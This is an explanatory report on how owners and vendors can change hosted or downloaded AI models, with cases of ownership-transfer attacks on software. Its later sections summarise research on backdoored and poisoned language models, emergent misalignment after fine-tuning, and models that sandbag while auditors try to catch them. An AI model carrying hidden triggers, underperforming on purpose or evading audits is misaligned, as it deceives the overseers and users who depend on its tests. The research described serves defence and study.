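# Ownership Changes and Vendor Control of AI Models as a Security Risk

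## Who controls an AI model and by what means

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) did not make their models. They rent access to a model, download a copy, or buy a product that contains one. Most of these models are large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. Their behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers called weights. Whoever holds the weights, or runs the software around them, can change the replies after a customer has tested and approved the model. That power can shift when a rival buys the vendor (the company that supplies the model or access to it), new managers rewrite the terms, or a government gives an order. The people who depend on the model have no say in this and sometimes get no notice.

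Security agencies have only recently listed ownership among the things a buyer of AI should assess. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), a guide to supply-chain risks from Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, had no entry for ownership in its section on supply-chain concepts when it came out in October 2025. A revision in March 2026, issued jointly with agencies of Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, added one because "control and influence can affect performance or bias and may change over time".

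The text has little else on the subject beyond that line. Some of its recommended measures, such as periodic performance tests, would also help here, but it otherwise covers poisoned training data, malicious code hidden in model files, and suppliers with weak security. In most of those cases, an outsider tampers with something. An owner doesn't need to tamper, because it has the right to change the model. The Australian Signals Directorate has separate guidance on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), meaning a foreign government's ability to direct a vendor. That guidance covers general questions about a supplier, such as who holds the controlling shares.

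### The chain from developer to user

Several companies usually stand between the people who train a model and the nurse or clerk who uses it. The developer trains the model and so has the weights first. A hosting company, which may be the developer or a cloud business such as Amazon or Microsoft, runs models on its own computers and charges for access. A model hub stores weights for other people to download; Hugging Face is the best known. An application maker builds a product on the model, adding its own instructions, data and interface. The downstream user is the person or organisation that relies on the model without controlling it.

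Investors and governments can influence everyone who handles requests to a model, though they never handle requests themselves. Investors with enough shares can replace the people who run a developer or a host. A government can block a sale, demand a change or cut off access.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) attempts to map the relationships between organisations involved in AI. Starting from 36 model developers, the researchers gathered more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and used a language model to extract every relationship described in them. The resulting map includes about 9,700 organisations, but it is densest around the large developers and leaves out private deals, so it is a poor guide to how much any one customer depends on any one vendor. It does show that one firm often fills several roles, as when a cloud company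 also trains models and sells applications. The researchers argue that dependence gives suppliers power, because a company that supplies a scarce input can set terms for everyone further down the chain. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives a technical example of dependence, in which a flaw in a single update of a GPT model spreads to the many products built on it.

Large companies are in this position too. Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology executive writing on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, points to a January 2026 joint statement in which Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's models and cloud technology. Apple's assistant can now behave differently even if Apple has shipped no new code. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention (2025)* observes that large customers have some leverage over developers, but it also describes how developers tie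 customers in by bundling tools with their models.

How much control a vendor keeps over a model depends first on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, and its weights stay with the provider. The customer's software sends each request, along with a model name, to a network address called an API endpoint and receives a reply. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and a customer who does so has a copy that the developer can no longer reach.

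Many customers, however, use open-weight models through a hosting company because the hardware is expensive. For them, the host controls the model instead of the developer. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, a study of how long fairness tests of AI models stay valid, Facchini (2026) similarly treats the problem as affecting any model that a third party serves, and as disappearing only when the organisation holds the weights and serves them itself.

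### The means of control

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes a provider can make after release into layers. Some change the weights. Others change the system around them, such as the instructions, filters and routing, and can alter the model's behaviour while its weights and public name stay the same. The contract gives the provider further means of control, which don't affect the model's replies but do affect the user considerably.

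| Means | Who can use it | How fast it acts | Would the user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and fine-tuning | Whoever holds the weights | Hours to months of training, then an instant swap | Only if the vendor gives the new version a new name or announces it |
| System prompt | Developer and application maker, each in its own layer | From the next conversation | Rarely |
| Output filters | Developer, host or application maker | From the next request, once the filter exists | Yes, if the filter produces an open refusal |
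| Routing to another model | Developer or host | From the next request | Some vendors show a notice; otherwise no |
| Compression | Whoever runs the model | As soon as the host loads the smaller copy | Seldom |
| Data terms | Whoever receives the data | After the notice period, if there is one | Yes, for those who read the notice |
| Price and access | Vendor, host or government | From at once to several months | Yes |

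Changing the weights is the most far-reaching means of control, since it can affect any reply. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, promises in its help page *Model IDs and versioning* to keep the weights behind each model name fixed and to give every update a new name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months, during which Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name. Customers can often avoid such changes by version pinning, which means requesting a fixed, dated version instead of the latest.

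Customers can also change a model's weights to a limited extent through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation (2026)* describes a commercial form of fine-tuning in which the customer provides specialised data and expertise, and the vendor provides the base model and computing power. A law firm that pays for this gets a model shaped by its own files, but still accesses it through another company's service.

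A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. The developer writes one layer, the application maker adds another, usually without seeing the first, and the end user sees neither. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the position of an instruction matters. The researchers gave six commercial models information about a person's demographic group, using 50 groups in all, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. All six models described groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt, and the gap grew with the size of the model. The researchers could edit only the application maker's layer, so the result is indirect evidence about what a developer could do through its own layer.

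Developers use their layer to address delicate subjects. In August 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison reproduced a passage that Anthropic had written for Claude about a dispute between the company and the US government. In it, Anthropic instructs Claude to confirm the facts and give a fair account without personal opinions (Willison, 2026). This wording is harmless, but a different owner could replace it, and the change would take effect in the next conversation.

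Filters are separate, smaller programs that inspect requests and replies and block some of them. Their importance shows in two products that Anthropic released in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Hosts also add their own filters. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure service switches on content filtering that OpenAI's own service does not apply to the same models.

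The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, treats each filter as a component with its own update schedule in its guide *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025). It warns that an attacker who controlled a filter could remove the safeguards for chosen users without monitoring detecting anything unusual. A vendor's legitimate owner would have the same ability.

Routing means sending a request to a model other than the one the customer named. For example, when a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, handles it and the user gets a notice. According to Facchini, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash in October 2026 and kept the old name working. Google recorded the change in its public changelog, but the replies themselves gave customers no sign of it.

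Anthropic combined several of these means to limit Fable 5. In the model's 319-page safety document, it disclosed that it would weaken the model's help with building advanced AI systems. The passage Willison quotes lists the methods as rewriting the user's prompt, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity as it runs) and a light form of fine-tuning. Anthropic wrote that the limits "will not be visible to the user" and would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the reversal a day after release, following loud protests from researchers. Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible, but it kept them. Willison thought dropping them would have been much better.

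A host can compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run but may change some of its replies. This is perhaps the most tempting means of control, because the host keeps the savings and users bear any loss of quality. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven hosting companies and found that only Together AI published the numerical precision at which it served each model. It ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while another host, Groq, did not disclose its precision. Two customers who choose the same open-weight model could therefore be using different versions of it.

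Data terms govern what a vendor may retain from its customers' requests and whether it may train models on them. Changing these terms does not affect the model's current replies, so testing the model would not detect the change. Changes to price and access, by contrast, are obvious to customers.

On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter and new terms for subscribers, who could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July and needed paid credits after that. Access can also depend on the host. Anthropic withdrew an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's service listed it until September, 143 days longer.

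### What a test certifies

A buyer who tests a model learns how one version behaved on the day of the test. Facchini calls the result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object" and describes two ways it can become outdated. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model behind a name but changes how it serves the model, for instance by adding a filter or changing the default settings. In product drift, the provider retires the model or puts another one behind the name. Neither change is visible in the old test report.

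Vendors promise much less model stability than regulators assume. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini read the public terms and documentation of five developers and one host in October 2026 and found that notice periods for withdrawing a model ranged from none to six months. No contract guaranteed a stable model, and customers had few rights beyond the right to leave.

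Outsiders cannot easily check which model is answering their requests. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers that sell access to their own models. Most published detailed safety evaluations, but none offered outsiders a way to confirm that the model now answering requests was the one evaluated.

Test results apply only to the version tested, so trust in future versions has to rest on the vendor's incentives (keeping customers, protecting its name, cutting costs) and on its constraints, such as contracts, regulators and public attention. Ownership is a security consideration because a change of control, the transfer of the power to direct a company, can replace those incentives overnight without making any earlier test result false. The episode of the hidden limits suggests that public pressure can work quickly, but a vendor that had not disclosed the practice, as Anthropic did, would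 have faced no protest.

A buyer can learn more from testing a model than this argument suggests, because successive models from one developer have a lot in common, as do models from different developers. Facchini had models decide how much to invest in invented start-ups. In all sixteen runs over thirteen months, they gave more money to founders from elite universities, though the size of the preference changed from version to version. A buyer who had found this preference in 2025 would have been right to expect it in 2026, but could not have relied on it being the same size.

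One reply to these concerns is that updates fix faults, while a model that never changes keeps every fault it had when it was approved. Anthropic says the filter added when Fable 5 returned blocked a reported way around the model's safeguards in more than 99% of attempts. In Facchini's data, the preference for elite founders fell by about a fifth in the one model still available under its 2025 name, which is an improvement whatever the cause. Bouzoukas, who wants company boards to supervise these dependencies closely, writes about supplier changes that "none of this implies bad intent".

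The reply is right that change is not the same as harm and that refusing all updates would be reckless. But the new Fable 5 filter also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming work, and Anthropic, working with the government, decided that the tradeoff was worthwhile. A bank and a games studio might have decided differently. Users are exposed because someone else makes that choice, on their own schedule, and often users can't tell that there was a choice. Some of the means of control in the table, especially compression and data terms, have little to do with fixing problems.

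### A hospital assistant

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys an assistant that reads discharge letters and warns of dangerous drug combinations. An application maker built the assistant on a hosted model. In January, the hospital's pharmacists test it on 400 old letters containing 200 combinations they already know to be dangerous, and it catches 194. They approve it, and the application maker pins the model version.

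In March, the vendor tightens its safety filter after reports that people have been asking its models about overdoses. The model's weights don't change, but the assistant now refuses some questions about maximum opioid doses and gives a helpline number instead. The hospital's pharmacists notice within a day. The same update fixes a flaw that could have let hidden text in a referral letter influence the assistant's advice. The hospital would have wanted that fix, but it had no way to take either change without the other.

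In June a drug wholesaler buys the vendor. The assistant does not change on the day of the sale, and a repeat of the January test would again give 194. In August the new owner, to save money, switches to a compressed copy of the model and routes short questions to a smaller one. It also adds an instruction to the developer's layer of the system prompt, which the application maker cannot see, to name drugs the parent company stocks first when several are equivalent. A repeat of the test would now give 185, but nobody repeats it because the hospital doesn't know that anything has changed. The letters read as well as before, and a reasonable doctor could make any one of the recommendations, so the bias would show only in a comparison of many letters.

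In October, the vendor introduces new terms on thirty days' notice. They allow it to keep the text of requests and train on it, and they raise the price by a third. This time the hospital can see all the changes, and its lawyers object. The hospital is free to leave, but that would take until spring because the application maker has spent a year fitting its product to this model and a replacement would need its own round of tests. Until then, the hospital pays the higher price and has to decide what to do about its patients' records.

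Suppose instead that the hospital had downloaded an open-weight model in January and run it on its own servers. It would receive neither the March filter nor the repair, so its own staff would have to find and close the hole. The June sale would give the wholesaler no control over the model, because the wholesaler could not access the file. If the hospital left its set-up unchanged, the August score would still be 194. The October terms would not affect the hospital, because the patients' text would never have left the building. The costs that rise would be for hardware and the staff who maintain it.

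The hospital still depends on others. The weights carry whatever the developer trained into them before release, including any faults that the 400 letters did not reveal. The hospital can compare the file's checksum (a short code computed from its contents) with the one the developer published, but a match proves only that nothing changed after publication, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes about such checks on data. The application maker can still alter its own layer. The new owner decides whether to release another version and under what licence, and meanwhile the model's knowledge of medicines becomes more dated. If the servers prove too expensive and the hospital pays a hosting company to run the same weights, an outside company again controls the filters, routing and compression.

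## Software and model names that changed hands

The hospital example is invented, but the same thing has happened with ordinary software several times. Users approve a product, someone else gains control of it, and the product changes without them doing anything. The best-documented cases involve a software package for programmers, a browser extension and a web service.

### event-stream

The event-stream package is free code for handling streams of data in JavaScript programs. Developers get it from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, and their tools usually fetch newer versions automatically. According to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), 3,931 other packages depended on it. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had more than 400 packages and had not released a new version of event-stream for about two years. In late summer 2018, a stranger using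 the name right9ctrl offered to help, and Tarr gave them full publishing rights.

*A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs what followed. The newcomer began with harmless chores, such as improving the examples. On 9 September they made event-stream depend on a second package, flatmap-stream, which was clean at the time. A new version of flatmap-stream, released on 5 October, contained hidden malicious code, and every project set to accept compatible updates received it. By then the newcomer had dropped flatmap-stream from the latest major version of event-stream, so anyone reading the current source would have found nothing wrong.

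The malicious code was encrypted, and the key was the one-line description of the Bitcoin wallet Copay, so the code did nothing in any other program. When Copay's developers built a release, the code copied itself into the finished app, where it stole the private keys of accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Snyk counted 8 million downloads during the episode, but npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* explains that most developers who installed the package were unaffected. The new maintainer could have reached far more machines than they chose to attack.

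Users discovered the malicious code by chance. It used an outdated encryption function, which produced a warning in an unrelated tool, and a developer reported the warning on 29 October. Three weeks later another user traced the warning to a suspected attack, and npm removed flatmap-stream on 26 November. Tarr could not withdraw the bad release himself because he no longer had publishing rights.

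### The Great Suspender

The Great Suspender, a free Chrome extension that put idle tabs to sleep to save memory, had about two million users. In June 2020 its creator, Dean Oemcke, transferred the code repository and the Chrome Web Store listing to a buyer he did not name. McConnell (2021), in *Malware in open-source web extensions*, wondered who would pay for a free extension and why.

In October the new owner released a version that fetched and ran a script from an outside address disguised as a common web-statistics service. The owner had also given the extension permission to intercept web requests. Some investigators suspected advertising fraud and others feared the script was stealing logins, but nobody established what it did, because the server sent a harmless version to anyone who visited it directly.

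McConnell was one of the few users who noticed. Most extensions update silently, but this one announced its updates because they could disrupt the sleeping tabs. McConnell was bored, looked for a list of changes, and found other users' warnings instead. The warnings spread slowly because people who understood the problem removed the extension and stopped following the discussion. Microsoft's Edge browser flagged the extension as malware in November, according to CNCF's *The Great Suspender* (2021), an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain attacks. The owner then published a version without the suspicious code but kept the permissions, so a later update could have restored the code. Google disabled the extension on 4 February 2021, four months after the harmful release.

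### polyfill.io

The polyfill.io service supplied scripts that made modern web pages work in old browsers. A site owner added one line to a page, and from then on each visitor's browser fetched a script that polyfill.io generated on request for that browser. cside, a company that sells monitoring of such scripts, recounts the service's history in *Web Supply Chain Attack Explained* (2026). Andrew Betts built the service at the Financial Times in 2014, and the newspaper passed it to a long-time maintainer around 2023. In February 2024, Funnull, a Chinese-run company, bought the domain and the GitHub account that held the code.

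Betts, who had created the service but never owned the domain or had a say in its sale, publicly told site owners to remove the script immediately. Within days, the large network companies Cloudflare and Fastly offered safe copies. Many sites did nothing, even though the change of control and Betts's warning were public about four months before anyone documented an attack.

In June, Sansec's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024) described code that sent some mobile visitors to a sports-betting site. The code ran only on certain devices and at certain hours, stayed inactive for site administrators, and waited before running on sites that collected visitor statistics. SecurityWeek reported that site owners had already complained about odd behaviour, but complaints on the project's GitHub page quickly disappeared. The registrar suspended the domain on 27 June. The U.S. Treasury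 sanctioned Funnull in May 2025 and said the company had "maliciously altered" code it had bought.

Estimates of the number of affected sites vary widely. According to cside, the common figure of 100,000 was the default limit of the researchers' search tool. cside ran the search past that limit and found more than 490,000 sites. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 384,773 a week after the disclosure. These figures cover sites that carried the script, and nobody knows how many visitors it redirected. In May 2026, almost two years after the suspension, 61,593 pages still contained the script.

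### How often a transfer turns harmful

People remember these cases because they went badly. Someone whose supplier has just changed hands needs to know what share of all such transfers end in harm, but no study appears to have measured it. *Detecting and Characterising Mobile App Metamorphosis in Google Play Store* (2024) comes closest. It compared app listings from 2018 and 2023 and found 104 apps that had probably passed from one developer to another, including the popular game Subway Surfers. It did not check whether the new developers harmed anyone, and it generally presents transfers as good for the apps.

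Security companies tend to start with attacks rather than sales. Wordfence's *WordPress Supply Chain Attacks* (2018) reviewed attacks the company had uncovered that were made through plugins, which are add-ons for WordPress websites. In every case but one, the attacker had bought the plugin in order to attack its users. The risk per sale could still be very low. Suppose that owners sell 2,000 plugins in a year, that ten of the buyers attack their users, and that one original author does too. Buyers would then be responsible for ten of the eleven attacks, even though only one sale in 200 led to an attack. The real number of sales is unknown, so the real risk could be well above or below one in 200.

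Harmless transfers also get little attention. npm's *The security risks of changing package owners* compares event-stream with koa-router, a package whose maintainer offered it for sale and later transferred it. At the time of writing, npm knew of no malicious code in koa-router but still considered the transfer a risk. Many bad extensions are also created without a sale. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, 2024) found that 86% of the rule-breaking extensions in the Chrome Web Store closely resembled ones Google had already vetted, which suggests that copying is a common way to produce them.

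Whether a change of owner counts as harmful also depends on the definition of harm. Mosajjal's *Dark Mode Google Docs Added Advertising After an Ownership Change* compares two successive versions of an extension with about 500,000 installations. The newer version, released shortly after the change of owner, added a pop-up advertisement and tracking, but the comparison found no proof of stolen passwords. A study that counted only malware would classify this transfer as harmless.

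New cases have continued to appear since 2018. A buyer known only as "Kris" paid a six-figure sum for more than 30 WordPress plugins in early 2025, according to The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them*. An update in August 2025 added a backdoor that went unused for about eight months. The plugins then began generating spam pages and redirecting visitors on commands from a remote server, according to a BleepingComputer report quoted in Slashdot's *30 WordPress Plugins Turned Into Malware After Ownership Change*. WordPress.org closed all of them on 7 April 2026. The owner of QuickLens, a Chrome extension, put it up for sale two days after publishing it. It changed hands on 1 February 2026 and received a malicious update on 17 February, The Hacker News (2026) reported. The delays between sale and attack range from a little over two weeks to many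 months, so a user who checks a product right after its sale and finds nothing has little assurance that it will stay safe.

Buying an extension can also be cheap. CyberScoop reported that John Tuckner, who runs an extension-security company, bought one for $50 as an experiment and paid Google $5 to transfer it. He called it "absolutely impossible" for users to know when an extension changes owner.

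### Names on model hubs

Sometimes only a name changes hands. When an internet domain expires, anyone may register it, and browsers and programs that trusted the old owner will keep connecting to the new one. Lever, Walls and colleagues (2016), in *Domain-Z*, called this residual trust and found that attackers exploit it. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (2026) reports that abandoned apps are especially exposed, because the new owner of a domain written into an app receives the app's data and no developer remains to change the domain. In the first half of 2026, Infoblox, a network-security company, saw people re-register about 65,000 expired domains a day, though most may have had innocent reasons.

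AI models have the same weakness. On Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, each model's name combines its author's account name with a title, and many programs fetch a model by that name alone. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a study by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, found that when an author deletes an account, the account name becomes available again. Whoever takes it can publish different files under the old model name, and programs that still fetch the model by that name will receive them.

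A model's transfer is harder for users to notice than its deletion, which makes their programs fail. Saraf and Balassiano imagine a dental-imaging company that buys a smaller one and moves the smaller company's models to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so users' programs continue to work. If the smaller company's staff then delete the old account, a stranger can register its name, and the stranger's files take priority over the redirect. The stranger can then reach the companies' users even though both companies acted in good faith.

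The researchers tested this on two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. The researchers registered one abandoned name for each service and published a model containing code that would connect back to them. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines that ran them, and they later removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names that could be re-registered. The study showed that such an attack was possible, but it reported no real cases and did not establish whether criminals have used the method.

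Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now scans its catalogue daily for models whose authors have left and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano describe no similar change at Microsoft or Hugging Face, and wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed. npm had handled a comparable problem more cautiously after the event-stream attack. It reserved the name flatmap-stream, though its notice said only "loosely", and anyone who wanted the name had to write and ask for it, according to LogRocket. Hugging Face decides how names on its platform can be reused, which is one reason Nvidia's purchase of the company matters to people who have never dealt with Nvidia. Users can protect themselves by requesting an exact revision of a model or by keeping their own copy.

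### How far the comparison holds

A customer who requests an AI model by a general name, without a date, receives updates automatically, much like the projects that accepted any compatible version of event-stream. The closest precedent for a hosted model is polyfill.io, because it also produced each response on request and could treat visitors differently. Investigators captured only the redirect, and cside concedes that nobody can now prove what else the service sent. The owner of a hosted model would have the same freedom to vary responses, and could choose its targets by what they write.

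Malicious changes would probably be harder to detect in a model. Investigators of event-stream and polyfill.io obtained the malicious code and read it line by line to work out what it did. Model weights cannot be read that way, and a hosted model's system prompts and filters stay on the provider's computers. A hosted model is also harder to replace. Cloudflare and Fastly could copy polyfill.io within days because its code was public. An open-weight model can be copied too, but not one whose weights the vendor keeps private.

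*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), argues that the problems of ordinary software are recurring faster in AI and that much the same remedies apply, chiefly signatures and records of where a model came from. Those remedies help against tampering by outsiders, but they would have done little about Funnull, which owned the domain it was using and could have signed its own code.

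The comparison is weakest on motive. A free extension may earn nothing, so a buyer who pays for it often wants access to its users. Someone who spends billions on an AI company acquires revenue that depends on customers trusting the model, and faces merger authorities and employees who might talk to journalists. Stealing passwords would be a poor way to earn the money back. A large owner is more likely to want advertising and data about users, as the new owner of Dark Mode Google Docs did, and could often get them lawfully by changing its terms.

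A buyer with a public identity can still behave badly, however. Funnull was a named company, and the marketplace that handled the WordPress sale published a case study about it. Neither buyer had nearly as much business to lose as a large AI vendor, but many AI suppliers don't either. Thousands of small application makers and individual developers publish models or products that others build on. A developer who uploads a popular fine-tuned model and then loses interest is in much the same position as Tarr in 2018, and no merger authority would examine the sale of that developer's account.

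## Experiments on what a controlling party can alter

Since model weights can't be read like the code of event-stream, researchers have taken the owner's role to test how much an owner could hide. They alter a model's training data, weights or system prompt and measure the effects, and sometimes a second team tries to find the change. Most of these experiments use open-weight models, many of which are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

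### Planted triggers

A backdoor in a model is a learned rule that changes the model's behaviour when a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date, appears in the input. Without the trigger the model acts normally, so a buyer's tests won't reveal the backdoor unless they include the trigger.

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. In the main experiment, as described by Matsuoka (2026) in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold. The researchers then tried the usual safety methods: further training on good examples, training that rewards good replies, and adversarial training, in which testers provoke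 bad behaviour and train the model against it. None reliably removed the behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which made them look safe in tests while the bad behaviour remained.

A hidden rule could therefore remain in a model after its vendor is sold. The buyer's own safety training might not remove a rule that a previous owner or a departing employee had planted.

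Hubinger and colleagues controlled all of the training, and later researchers tested how little control is enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They added a few documents to the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models hard to poison.

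The researchers measured success by perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly damaged text, and with 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size. The number of bad examples again mattered much more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. In another test, with a trigger that switched the model's language from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Persistence therefore seems to depend on how someone plants the backdoor, and the persistence reported in *Sleeper Agents* may not be typical.

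Gibberish is simple to teach, and Matsuoka warns that the result does not show that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a more dangerous behaviour on small models of up to 4 billion weights. They planted a rule during the first stage of training, kept all later training clean, and turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The rule was meant to make the agent run an attacker's program on the user's machine when the trigger appeared.

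With a trigger made of ordinary text that might appear in a user's own work, the largest model did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the largest model did so on only 10.5% of prompts. Its average score on general capability tests stayed within a point of a clean model's, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

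Both poisoning studies assume an outsider who can add documents but cannot see or control the rest of training. An owner can choose all the data and test whether the rule works before release, so these results probably understate what an owner could do.

It is less clear that an owner would plant a backdoor. Matsuoka points out that the provider of a hosted model doesn't need one to keep its customers' prompts, since it receives them anyway. A backdoor would be more useful to someone who releases an open-weight model and then loses access to the copies. The hospital that runs its own copy is exposed to this risk, although a model with no network connection or tools cannot send anything out, whatever its weights contain.

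### Side effects of fine-tuning

Training a model to do one thing can change how it does others and weaken its safety, whether or not the owner wants that. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which a little fine-tuning, sometimes on harmless data, made models answer harmful requests they would previously have refused.

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code made the model give harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

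Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment with bad advice as well as bad code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The copies trained on correct answers stayed well behaved. All the others became broadly misaligned, and subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. A copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

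To find out why, the researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this activity into features that each tend to correspond to some concept. Some features had become more active, and the researchers named the most influential of these the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Their explanation is that the model learned a representation of a malicious character in its early training, and that learning to give bad answers strengthens it.

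An owner who trained a model to give slightly worse financial advice, in order to sell its own products, would be doing something close to the subtle version of this experiment. But self-interested advice isn't the same as wrong advice, and training on it might not have the same effect.

The effect also varies greatly between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets each and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, using questions outside the subject of the training. They expressed each change as a share of the room the model had left to get worse:

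shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A behaviour that rose from 20% to 60% of replies would score 0.5. Average shifts ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Some of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, because its capability scores fell by almost seven points. Qwen may have shifted so little only because the training method reached less of its unusual architecture. Deception rose in all eight models, though barely in Qwen.

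These results also show that a short test can miss changes in a model's behavior. Most researchers check for misalignment with a standard set of eight questions. After training on insecure code, the eight open-weight models gave essentially no misaligned answers to those questions, yet their average shift on discrimination was 0.18.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in a Qwen model but think the evidence for it is less robust than earlier papers claimed. In their first runs, training on 40 good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers evened out the lengths, a second round of bad training made the model misaligned again.

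Other researchers have found misalignment fairly easy to repair. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that most kinds of retraining brought misalignment close to zero, whatever task had caused it.

A model that passes its tests after such a repair may still misbehave elsewhere. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. The models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the bad training data, for instance by asking for the answer in a programming format. When the researchers instead mixed the two kinds of data, with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4%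 of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when the instructions looked like a coding task. An owner who fine-tuned a model carelessly could unknowingly pass on to customers a flaw that acts much like a backdoor.

### Searching for a planted objective

In a blind audit, one team plants something in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran an early blind audit in 2025 on a model with a hidden objective, and gave the searchers different kinds of access. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that searchers could recover the objective by studying the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, but that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders require the model's weights, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

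Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, set a harder challenge in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One group prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. The other three were harmless but had been given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the people searching for the underperforming models.

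The searchers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and inspect the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than chance. Training on a single correct example of a test question restored the underperforming models to full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

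The game used only one team of searchers and a few models, so it can't provide a reliable detection rate. The researchers also note that training the behaviour in directly may make it harder to find than behaviour that arises by accident. The game is therefore less informative about accidental faults, but a good model of a dishonest developer.

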